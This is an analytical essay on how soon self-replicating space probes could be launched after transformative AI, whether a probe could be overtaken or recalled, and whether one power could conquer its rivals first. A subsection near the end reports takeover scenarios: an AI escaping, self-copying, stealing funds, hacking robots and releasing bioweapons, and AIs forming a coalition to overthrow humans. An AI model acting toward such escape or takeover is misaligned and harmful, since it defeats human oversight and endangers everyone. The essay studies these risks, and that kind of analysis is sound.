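Without such a study, people guess how long ordinary research would take and divide by a speed-up. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, a tenfold speed-up. They expect this once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if computing power stops growing and AI doesn't improve itself in a feedback loop. A forum post, *The future will be weirder than that*, supposes that 500 more years of ordinary progress would surely be enough to develop self-replicating probes, and that superhuman AI working 100 times faster could do it in about five years, whereas a tenfold speed-up would mean fifty.

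Testing makes very large speed-ups less useful. Suppose a tenth of those 500 years goes to experiments that have to happen in sequence and can't be sped up. AI working at 100 times human speed would finish everything else in four and a half years, but the experiments would still take fifty. To test a replicator properly, engineers have to let it build a copy and then see whether the copy can build another. A probe that takes 87 years to reach Alpha Centauri also has to last that long. Engineers can age individual parts quickly with heat and radiation. A full test of the whole machine would still take as long as the flight, though someone desperate to leave could skip it.

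Most evidence on how much AI already speeds up research concerns AI research itself. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, cites two studies with self-reported productivity gains of around twofold and fourfold, and notes that both come with strong cautions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

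METR also warns that benchmarks of AI research can mislead, because an AI may solve textbook problems well and still be unable to improve the highly optimised algorithms behind the leading models. All this bears more on when transformative AI arrives than on how long a launch takes afterwards, because a rocket engineer usually can't test an idea overnight, as a programmer can in a data centre.

### Forecasts and doubts

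In the boldest forecast, which Epoch AI quotes, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop technologies like "near-light-speed spacecraft" within a year or two. Stone estimates that building a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years, and Armstrong and Sandberg's plan implies about 36.

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Cotra's is about inventing the technology, while Stone's and Armstrong and Sandberg's are about building a swarm with technology that already exists. Somebody could accept all three and expect the spacecraft in two years and the swarm decades later. Over 48 doublings, Stone's range works out at five to fifteen months per doubling, close to Binder's rate of one doubling a year. Stone concedes that the range is subjective and thinks that turning asteroid rock into collectors might take only days or weeks, in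 which case the 20-year minimum may be too long.

The starting points differ too. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a milestone called self-sufficient AI, when a population of AIs has enough robots, mines, power plants and chip factories to keep growing even if every human died. In January 2026 Cotra thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not to happen within ten. A later issue of Planned Obsolescence describes a more advanced milestone, when people would only get in the way of making AI. Cotra thinks AI would by then outdo people at any physical task with a measurable outcome, including sending something to space.

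The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds this timetable very unlikely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra published by Asterisk, Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Lee once wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later they still hadn't, though they needed no obvious breakthrough. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots. Robots can't heal as people do, so one with a worn-out elbow has to go back to the factory.

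Lee also doubts that AI would have enough knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge exists only in workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on those jobs because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Cotra also thinks robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and that superintelligent AI might skip ordinary robots and invent tiny self-replicating machines.

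Lee's doubts matter most for a self-replicating probe, because no technician can reach its descendants. Lee accepts that AI could direct willing human workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. If AI that can do this counts as transformative, the interval between transformative AI and the first launch includes the whole wait for capable robots. If transformative AI must also do the physical work, much of the delay Lee expects comes before the interval, which could then be short even though the launch is far off.

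Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful applications and adopting those applications. They argue that even if the methods improve quickly, the large economic effects will take decades because people and organisations can change only so fast. Binder thinks slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by only a few years. The argument is also weaker for a first launch, because one determined company or government could go ahead while everyone else was still adapting. Slow institutional change would also delay a treaty or a world government.

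### Short, middle and long intervals

The table applies the sum to three sets of assumptions. Each case starts with a million tons of machinery in space and assumes 11 doublings for the first launch and 48 for a swarm of Mercury's mass. Starting with a thousand tons would add 10 months to the short interval, 10 years to the middle one and 20 years to the long one.

The middle case has the best support, mainly because its doubling time comes from industries that exist. Its research time has much weaker support, since nobody knows whether a century of ordinary progress would be enough to build a replicator. If industry also sped up with experience, so that its doubling time halved every five doublings until it reached a month, the first launch in the middle case would come after about 18 years and a swarm after about 22. A launch could also take longer than in the long case, since eleven doublings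 at Freitas's rate would alone take more than 570 years.

| Interval | Research time | Doubling time | First launch | Full swarm | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 years | 1 month | About 3 years | About 6 years | Cotra is right about research. Robots and chips can multiply almost as fast as Binder's solar panels, supplies are close by, and builders do little testing. |
| Middle | 10 years | 1 year | About 21 years | About 58 years | A century of ordinary research is enough and AI does it in a decade. Industry in space grows as fast as Binder's automated economy on Earth. |
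| Long | 50 years | 2 years | About 72 years | About 146 years | The replicator needs 500 years of ordinary research and AI speeds this up only tenfold. Repairs, scarce parts and slow transport halve the rate of growth. |

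## A probe launched before unification: whether it can be overtaken or recalled

In the middle case, the first probe leaves about 37 years before a full swarm is ready. A singleton that formed during those years would be too late to stop the launch. But it would probably have far more energy than whoever launched the probe, so it could send a faster probe to the same star. It could also radio the first probe an order to stand down.

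### Overtaking

Suppose the first probe flies at speed v₁ to a star at distance L, and a chaser leaves d years later at a higher speed v₂. The probe arrives L/v₁ years after its launch, and the chaser arrives d + L/v₂ years after the same moment. The chaser gets there first if its total is smaller, and Sandberg rearranges this into a condition on the delay:

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

Alpha Centauri is 4.37 light-years away. A probe at 5% of light speed takes 87 years to get there and a chaser at 50% takes just under nine, so the chaser can leave up to about 79 years later and still arrive first. A probe at 80% takes only five and a half years, and even a chaser at 99% takes 4.4, so it would have to leave within about a year.

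The longer the trip, the later a faster probe can leave and still catch a slower one, because the travel time it saves grows in proportion to the distance. A chaser at 99% of light speed could leave 24 years after the same 80% probe if the target were 100 light-years away, and 600,000 years after it if the target were the Andromeda galaxy. Sandberg calculates that, for a trip of a billion light-years, probes that already fly close to the speed of light should wait a year if that would make them faster by a billionth of light speed.

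This advantage disappears once both sides fly as fast as a probe can survive. At 87% of light speed, interstellar gas heats the front of a probe with about 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than thirty times the strength of sunlight at Earth. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed. A long, thin probe could go faster, and a heavier one could survive larger grains of dust, but there is still a limit. If both sides have reached it, v₁ equals v₂ and the chaser never catches up.

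A chaser could also try to hit the probe in flight. If a chaser traveling at 50% of the speed of light left ten years after a probe traveling at 5%, it would catch up about 0.56 light-years from home, and each gram of it would strike with the energy of about 2,700 tons of TNT. But it would first have to find a small, dark object whose exact course may be unknown.

### Waiting for a faster ship

People planning a launch can do this sum in advance and decide to stay at home. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this the incentive trap. A civilisation may keep putting off its departure because it expects later travellers to overtake anyone who leaves now. But if speeds grow exponentially, there is a best time to go. The total time to arrival is

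t + τ₀ ÷ 2^(t/h)

where t is the wait, τ₀ is how long the trip would take with today's craft, and h is the time in which speeds double. At first, each year of waiting saves more than a year of travel. Later it saves less, and waiting any longer means arriving later. For Barnard's Star, about six light-years away, Kennedy assumed that speeds grow by 1.4% a year and found a minimum of 712 years from 2006.

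The astrophysicist René Heller used a faster growth rate in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017). Top speeds grew by about 4.7% a year between a steam locomotive of 1804 and Voyager 1, doubling every 15 years. At that rate, waiting no longer brings an earlier arrival once the trip takes less than about 22 years (the doubling time divided by ln 2). For Alpha Centauri, that corresponds to about 20% of light speed. A probe that could leave today at 5% would therefore arrive sooner if it waited 30 years and left at 20%, taking 52 years in total instead of 87. The best departure speed rises with distance, to 36% for Sirius and 57% for the star 70 Ophiuchi.

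Heller warns that small changes in the growth rate greatly change the results, and the growth in speed over two centuries of trains and rockets is a weak guide to growth after transformative AI. If speeds doubled every five years, the relativistic version of Heller's calculation would put the best speed for a trip to Alpha Centauri at about half the speed of light. Rapid progress therefore gives people more reason to wait for a fast ship, which would leave more time for a singleton to form.

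That only restrains people who want to arrive early. Someone who expects a ban wants to leave early, and may not mind a slow trip. Kennedy also thinks it irrational to wait just for fear that better technology will make the journey redundant, since growth may change. In a passage Centauri Dreams quotes, Kennedy suggests that a civilisation able to make several launches could encourage people to go by telling them that others would be there to welcome them or would follow soon after with newer technology. Launches made for these reasons would bring the first departure forward, but the early ones would be the easiest to overtake.

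### Orders and brakes

A radio message is the fastest possible chaser. If someone sends an order T years after the launch, it catches a probe that is still in flight

T ÷ (1 − v/c)

years after the launch. An order sent ten years late catches a probe at half the speed of light after 20 years. At 99% of light speed it takes 1,000 years, by which time the probe is 990 light-years away, and people at home would wait another 990 years to learn whether it had obeyed. If the probe were only going to Alpha Centauri, it would have landed long before. The order would find it there 14.4 years after launch, with almost ten years of building already done.

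The table shows how long after a launch to Alpha Centauri each kind of pursuer can leave and still arrive before the probe.

| Speed of first probe | Flight time | Chaser at 50% | Chaser at 99% | Radio order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 437 years | 428 years | 433 years | 433 years |
| 5% | 87 years | 79 years | 83 years | 83 years |
| 20% | 22 years | 13 years | 17 years | 17 years |
| 50% | 9 years | Never | 4.3 years | 4.4 years |
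| 80% | 5.5 years | Never | 1 year | 1.1 years |
| 99% | 4.4 years | Never | Never | 16 days |

Even an order that arrives in time can't realistically bring the probe home, because the probe carries fuel only for braking. In the 2013 plan, using fission to brake from half the speed of light multiplies the launch mass by a million, and fuel for flying back at that speed would multiply it by another million. The order would have to be something else, such as to fly past the star without stopping, or to land and build nothing.

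Recall also works only if the builders designed the probe to obey new orders. People fleeing a government can leave out the receiver. Loyal builders may also hesitate to include one, because a probe that accepts new orders will accept them from anyone who steals the codes. If a singleton forms by agreement, its members can hand over their codes, but if it forms by conquest, the losing side may have destroyed its codes. Forethought would have the AI enforcer on each probe accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote or when somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe. This works only for probes launched with an enforcer on board, so somebody must already control launches.

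A government could have a firmer hold on a probe that needs lasers at home to slow down. In 1984 the physicist Robert Forward proposed a laser-driven sail whose outer ring detaches near the destination and reflects light from those lasers back onto the inner part, slowing it. If the probe has no other brakes and the people who control the lasers refuse to fire them, it flies past the star without settling there. The light has to leave home years before the probe needs it, so the deadline for refusing is about the same as for sending a radio order, roughly 17 years after launch for a probe at 20% of light speed. Anyone who wants to escape this control will brake with rockets or a magnetic sail instead.

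### Races between unequal groups

In Sandberg's model, the richer group wins an open race by sending probes of the same mass to the same places, only faster. The poorer group could put everything into a few very fast probes aimed at the best targets, but the richer group could match those too, though it would miss some other targets at first. The poorer group therefore has to hide its choices or make them at random. Near the speed limit, where extra energy no longer helps much, the poorer group may also gamble on unreliable probes and hope that its rival's fail.

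Sandberg expects a richer group to wait for better technology unless the speed it would gain is smaller than its advantage in resources. If everyone waits until technology is mature, the weaker group loses, so it may prefer to launch early and in secret. That option also affects what it can demand in a negotiation. The table shows that a launch at 5% of light speed must stay hidden for about eighty years to be safe from a fast chaser, and one at 50% for little more than four years.

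A poorer group can also arrive first if it stops to gather resources. In an example from Sandberg, group 1 has 80% of a solar system's resources and travels directly to a target 200 light-years away at 83% of light speed, arriving after 240 years. Group 2 can reach only 55% of light speed and would need 361 years to travel there directly. If it first spreads to nearby stars and collects their resources, it can arrive after 214 years. Gathering for less than seven years isn't enough to win, and gathering for more than forty gives group 1 too long a lead.

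The result of this example depends heavily on its assumptions. The last leg takes 200 years even at the speed of light, so group 2's 214-year plan leaves at most 14 years for gathering resources. In that time group 2 covers less than eight light-years, a region with only a handful of stars, whereas in the model resources are spread evenly through space. Sandberg also warns that the plan may fail if new resources take long to put to use. Adding the 40 years that the 2013 plan implies for this would raise the total to 254 years, and group 2 would lose. Over two million light-years, the extra 40 years would hardly matter. Group 1 could also have gathered nearby resources itself, and Sandberg calls its failure to do so a major strategic mistake.

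This makes an escaped probe's first stop especially important to a government chasing it. A single probe has few resources when it lands, but it can then draw on those of a whole star system.

### Taking a star back

Sandberg assumes that nobody can take resources that somebody else has already claimed, because an advanced owner could destroy them all rather than surrender them. The invader would then have used resources on the attack and gained none, so attacking would be irrational unless the invader wanted something other than resources.

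If a government wants to stop a rival's colonists, they can't deter it by threatening to burn their own star system, because doing so would achieve the government's aim. The threat also requires an owner who can destroy a star system's worth of material, which a newly landed replicator can't do. Sandberg's assumption suits two mature civilisations competing for galaxies much better than it suits a government pursuing one runaway probe.

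Other arguments also favour the defender. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that an invasion ship, like a probe, has to carry braking fuel, which makes it much less efficient to send than a projectile. Robert Wiblin, drawing on an analysis by Beren Millidge, argues that known physics strongly favours the defence in wars between galaxies, and that mature civilisations will probably keep whatever galaxies they settle first.

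These arguments get weaker over short distances. A projectile meant only to destroy its target doesn't need to slow down. A 30-gram slug at 80% of light speed would hit with the energy of about 430,000 tons of TNT, and launching it would take half a million times less energy than launching the 2013 plan's fusion probe at the same speed. Defenders would have warning from when the light of the launch reached them until the slug arrived. For a slug at 99% of light speed, that is about 25,000 years if it comes from Andromeda, but only 16 days if it travels from the Sun to Alpha Centauri. Aiming would still be hard, and once the colony had spread over many asteroids, the attacker would have to hit all of them.

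The colony's age therefore matters as much as its distance. If it needs B years after landing before it can defend itself or send out copies, a chaser that arrives during those years may still be in time, and the condition becomes

d < L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) + B

If B is 40 years, a chaser travelling at 99% of light speed could leave up to 41 years after a probe bound for Alpha Centauri at 80%, compared with one year if B is zero. Freitas's replicator would spend 500 years building its first new probe, though it might be able to defend itself sooner. A government that missed the launch and learned of the colony only by seeing it would lose almost nine years to the light's trip back and the chaser's trip out.

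After that, force becomes dangerous for both sides. In *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth*, Cockell (2015) summarises Ian Crawford and Stephen Baxter's argument that projectile weapons in space may be too destructive for any civilisation to risk war. A colony that can launch probes can also launch projectiles at Earth. Fear of retaliation might keep the colony peaceful, but the same fear might force Earth's government to leave it independent.

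### Escaping altogether

An escaping group might prefer to stay out of range from the start. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong and colleagues assume that future people can expand manufacturing to use any resources they reach and can copy natural processes, including some mental ones. They conclude that any reasonably sized group in space could then escape or expand fairly easily. According to Cockell, escape depends on leaving early and at a substantial fraction of light speed, so that pursuers eventually have no chance of catching up.

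The overtaking condition shows that a head start protects a probe over long distances only if its pursuers can't fly faster. The expansion of the universe can also put a probe out of reach. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a probe launched at 80% of light speed can reach galaxies that are now up to about 7.6 billion light-years away, while one launched at 99% can reach galaxies up to 13.3 billion light-years away. The faster probe has about 3.4 billion more galaxies in range, and a pursuer launched at 80% that coasts all the way will never get to any of them.

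The refuge is less secure than it appears from those figures. If the chaser stops every billion years to build a launcher and accelerate again, its range grows by 60%, to about 12 billion light-years. A head start without extra speed gains very little. At the density of galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg use, a near-light-speed probe that leaves a year before an equally fast chaser can reach only about one galaxy that the chaser can't.

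Hiding may protect fugitives better than distance does. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a group heading for the edge of the reachable universe so fast that it is out of reach by the time the authorities work out its direction. They think this more plausible for a civilisation already spread over several stars. Alternatively, a mass exodus could send out more probes than anyone could chase. In either case, fugitives who get beyond the reachable universe no longer threaten the people they left, because they can't come back.

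To prevent such escapes, Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group could send "police probes" to most of the universe first, even if it didn't want to use what they found. The probes could remain almost unnoticed and act only against unauthorised activity. If the dominant group formed 1,000 years after the first escape, its probes could still arrive first at a galaxy a billion light-years away by flying faster by just a millionth of light speed, unless the escaped probes were already flying at the maximum possible speed.

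Armstrong and Sandberg think a central authority could control the expansion in the 2013 plan more easily than one made of many short hops, because the plan reaches nearly every star in two or three generations of replicators. But an order to a probe a billion light-years away takes at least a billion years to arrive, so the rules the police probes carry at launch are practically permanent. Rival powers would also have reason to send their own police probes before any common government existed. Armstrong and colleagues think the final form of human society in space may depend on who expands first.

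A probe that reaches a galaxy first can still lose part of it to a later one. *Relativistic Colonization* describes a probe of the 2013 type that flies to a galaxy, stops and then spreads. Ten thousand years later, somebody launches a second probe at the same speed that gathers material and copies itself without stopping, so that it reaches the whole galaxy almost at once. By then the first probe has spread at most ten thousand light-years from its landing place, so in a galaxy 100,000 light-years across, the second gets most of the stars. One commenter objected that a probe collecting material in flight has to bring it up to its own speed, which takes a great deal of energy and would slow the probe down. Even if this design fails, a later probe that builds faster after landing could overcome a small lead.

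### Which launches are final

The most likely early launch is one of the easiest to reverse. A heavy replicator traveling at 5% of light speed could leave decades before a swarm exists. If the owners of a finished swarm sent a chaser at 50% of light speed, it would reach Alpha Centauri about 42 years before the probe in the middle case. In the long case, where 74 years separate the first launch from the full swarm, it would arrive less than five years ahead. The singleton would need to know where the probe was going and form early enough to order the chase.

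If a probe leaves for a nearby star at 50% of light speed or more, there are only a few years in which to overtake it. It could still be stopped after it lands, until its colony can defend itself or send out copies, which might take decades, but stopping it then would probably require an attack. A later government might also be able to stop a probe that was built to obey orders from home or that needs lasers there to brake, but the builders decide whether to include those features before launch.

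A single probe cannot be recovered if it ignores orders and either flies at the maximum possible speed or goes somewhere nobody can trace. A mass launch of independent probes is also irreversible, because a government could overtake any one of them and still lose most of the others. To govern their destinations, it would need police probes that arrive first or enforcers already on board.

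## Conquest on Earth: one power outgrows or disarms its rivals

Whoever sends the police probes needs enough power on Earth to stop others from interfering. The quickest way to get that power may be for one country, company or AI to defeat all the others.

In the classic account, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), one project pulls so far ahead in AI that it gains a decisive strategic advantage and can form a singleton if it wants to. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, points out that the project might choose not to, and might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. It could help enforce a ban on unauthorised probes in much the same way, which would bring launches under control without a conquest.

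### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might be able to dominate its rivals without fighting them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could do this through economic growth alone. In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every thirty years, and economies that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same shares of world output. AI could change this by letting a country turn output into more labour, in the form of chips and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would speed up as an economy got bigger, so the biggest economy would grow fastest.

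Davidson illustrates this with an economy whose growth is proportional to the square of its output:

dY/dt = kY², which gives Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, and they don't trade. By the time the smaller one has grown 2.5-fold, to 100, the larger has grown tenfold, to 600, and its share of the total has risen from 60% to about 86%. When the smaller economy has almost tripled, the larger has 99% of the total. Soon afterwards the formula makes the larger economy infinite, so the formula can only describe growth until something runs out.

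Squaring output is a strong assumption, because it means that the growth rate doubles every time output doubles. That is the fast end of the range that Davidson and Hadshar took from past learning curves. At the slow end, the growth rate doubles only after output has doubled five times. The larger economy's share then rises only from 60% to 62% while the smaller one grows 2.5-fold. To reach 99%, the leader has to double its output about 21 times, compared with fewer than eight times under the squared formula. Binder's solar panels would allow only a little over eight doublings of energy use on Earth, so at the slow end the leader would probably have to expand into space to reach 99%. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

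### What a lead is worth

An obvious objection is that rivals won't wait to start growing. In Davidson's example they don't wait, and the smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one some months later. If two equal powers start at different times and both double at a steady rate, the delay gives the leader an advantage of

leader's output ÷ follower's output = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

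A three-month lead multiplies a power's output relative to its rivals' by eight if output doubles every month, but by only 1.2 if it doubles every year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it started growing at these rates three months before everyone else, its share would rise to 73% with monthly doubling and to 28% with yearly doubling.

Leads in AI are currently about that long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026.

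The gap seems to be longer in hacking, which is one of the more direct ways to turn AI into power over a rival. In October 2026, Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index with earlier closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, as it reports in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

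These figures are only a rough guide to one country's or company's lead over another. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A lead in AI also differs from a lead in industry, because a rival could match a model within three months and still need years to match the factories that the model helped build.

Kokotajlo argues that a short lead could be decisive even if AI improves gradually. Weapons have gone out of date quickly since the Industrial Revolution, and the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be worth as much as a thirty-year lead was then, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be. Kokotajlo put the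 chance that a single project would gain such an advantage in this kind of future at more than 30%.

By this calculation, with a tenfold speed-up, Raschka's 93 days would equal two and a half years of industrial-age progress, and the gap in hacking would equal five or six years. With a hundredfold speed-up, the 93 days would equal 25 years and the hacking gap more than fifty.

Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in the argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A project with 300 secret ideas in a field that produces 100 a year is three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead.

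A project that relies entirely on its own discoveries can keep its lead, measured in time. Kokotajlo compares it to a car that joins a motorway three seconds before an identical one. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the first car stays three seconds ahead. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, the follower gets those too, and the lead shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo still believes that a lead of four months to three years would be decisive, and that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start could probably get one. But keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff would usually be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been during the twentieth century.

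### Trade, copying and theft

If all the other countries trade with one another, they grow like a single large economy. To outgrow them, the leader needs more than half of world output, which no country has today. Davidson thinks AI could give one country that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

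An alliance that outgrew everyone else would not be a singleton unless its members gave up the power to act separately, and they might not trust each other enough to form the alliance at all. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Davidson suggests that a shared ideology might hold an alliance together, or that AI might help its members make promises they couldn't break. This is less of a problem for a single country, since its government can stop half of its own economy from breaking away.

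No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building chipmaking machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if its output doubled every month, it would recover the loss in about seven weeks. With yearly doubling, recovery would take 19 months, which would be much harder for a government to ask of its voters. The leader could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to end it to get better terms.

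Davidson takes copying more seriously. Inventing a technology is harder than imitating it, and the leader's own companies would help the imitators. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in a German factory, and those robots would build the next generation there. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home.

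Rivals could also steal the models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a security scale on which level five means a company can keep out the best-resourced governments. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and they can't reach four or five with a few months of quick fixes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a one-step lead would be enough for dominance. If AI improves through many small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29.

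Kokotajlo replies that spies won't work 10 or 100 times faster just because research does. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. How much such a delay helps the leader depends on the speed of growth. If a rival takes six months to steal a technology and put it to use, it falls behind 64-fold at one doubling a month, but only 1.4-fold at one doubling a year. Theft and copying would do much more to prevent a conquest if growth were slow.

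### Disarming a nuclear power

Even an enormous economic lead may not let one power control a rival that has nuclear weapons. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's and perhaps a thousand times North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two degrees of military dominance. A country might use AI to build far better drones, or a cyberweapon that destroys a rival's infrastructure, and defeat the rival in everything short of nuclear war. But the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. To take complete control, the country would have to remove that threat too, perhaps with sensors that reveal submarines, AI that finds every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived a first strike.

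Nobody has built any of these, and they would have to work almost perfectly the first time, since one missed submarine could destroy several cities. But a country that already had 99% of world output could afford to build defences on a scale no one has tried. It might also move so much of its industry into space that retaliation could no longer cripple it, although most of its people would presumably still live on Earth.

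Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, drawing on Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, mention a more ordinary obstacle. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, so a country with brilliant AI but few robots would have to wait for its factories to build more. The length of that wait depends on the doubling time.

### Sabotage before the lead is decisive

A rival that sees this coming has a strong reason to act early. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to treat AI projects the same way, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build AI that would let it dominate the rest, the others sabotage the project. They might start by spying, then tamper with training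 runs, then openly attack cooling systems and power plants, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. In their account, every state can foresee this response, so none tries to build such AI.

According to Hendrycks and colleagues, sabotage is much easier than protection. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in.

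Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage might delay AI but wouldn't stop it permanently. Algorithms and chips can improve without huge data centres, so developers could eventually pass today's frontier without such facilities. AI could also get very good at finding and fixing the weaknesses that hackers use. Saboteurs might then have no option but bombing, which could start the war they were trying to avoid.

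Sabotage that delays transformative AI by ten years would probably also delay the first launch by about ten years, leaving the interval between them roughly the same. To prevent a conquest after transformative AI has arrived, saboteurs would have to attack factories and power supplies quickly. If the number of factories doubled every month, a government that spent three months confirming its suspicions would face eight times as many.

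Whether anyone would attempt a conquest under these conditions depends partly on how each side ranks the possible outcomes. People who favour racing for AI see a prisoner's dilemma. Each side scores 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, so racing is better whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a mutual race to 1, because it could end in catastrophe, and the score for racing alone to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. The scores are meant only to rank the outcomes. Racing then gains nothing against a rival who holds back, but it is still better against a rival who races. Restraint therefore works only if each side believes that the other will also hold back.

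### Small groups and misaligned AI

The conqueror could also be a company. Davidson considers one that gets a temporary monopoly on the best AI and has to use it to build factories before competitors catch up. If the company acquired $1 trillion of productive physical capital and doubled it every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson thinks this unlikely, mainly because he expects machinery to double about once a year at first. He later added that it looked more plausible if the nine months began only after AI had finished rapidly improving its own software.

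Seizing a government might be easier than outgrowing all of them. People who stage a coup today need soldiers and officials to obey them, and some may refuse. With obedient AI in their place, a small group could run a state. It could also forbid the sales that spread technology abroad, which Davidson thinks an ordinary American government would struggle to do. A coup could give control of the leading country to people who want a singleton, though a coup in one country wouldn't create one by itself.

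AI could also take over for itself. If developers build systems with goals that conflict with human ones, those systems may seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. In a simple scenario from Hendrycks and colleagues, an AI escapes, copies itself into data centres around the world and steals money to fund its plans. It hacks humanoid robots, uses them to make and release biological weapons, and then slowly rebuilds industry under its control. In the comments on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagines a political version in which many AI systems form a coalition and overthrow the humans.

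Bostrom's definition covers both versions, as long as the AIs end up with one agency at the top. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a very rapid improvement in AI might not give any country a decisive advantage, since the country could lose control of its AI. That is a good reason for a government not to race, but it does little to rule out a singleton, because the AI could become one instead.

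Deterrence might also work poorly against an AI that had copies in many countries and didn't care about cities. The AI would still need electricity and chips, and it would need people to supply them until robots could. If it killed everyone too early, as in the story with biological weapons, it might have to spend decades rebuilding before it could launch a probe, but nobody else would be left to launch one first.

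Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another because AI can decide better or more cheaply. This could leave competing AIs in charge, each running a company or an army, with no singleton.

### Conquest or launch first?

The table compares two equal powers under the three intervals. The last column gives the lead that would give one of them 99% of their combined output.

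| Interval | First launch | Doubling time | Advantage from a 3-month lead | Advantage from a 7-month lead | Lead needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | About 3 years | 1 month | 8 times | 128 times | 6.6 months |
| Middle | About 21 years | 1 year | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 6.6 years |
| Long | About 72 years | 2 years | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 13 years |

Conquest is most likely to happen before the launch in the short case. A leader that kept a seven-month lead would have 128 times its rival's output within the first year and about two more years to disarm the rival. With a three-month lead it would have eight times the output, which is less than America's present advantage over Russia, so it would have to rely on some new weapon and would have very little time to test it.

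In the middle case, a lead like today's would be too small for one power to outgrow an equal rival. To do so, the leader would have to hold the rival back for more than six years, through export controls, sabotage or war. But 21 years is a long time for weapons research when AI can do a century of ordinary work in a decade, and finding submarines may well be easier than building a machine that can copy itself at another star. If conquest comes first, it will probably be because somebody learned to disarm a nuclear power. Even then, a three-month research lead would equal only two and a half years of ordinary progress, so the rival might have the same weapons, or a defence against them, before the leader had built enough to use.

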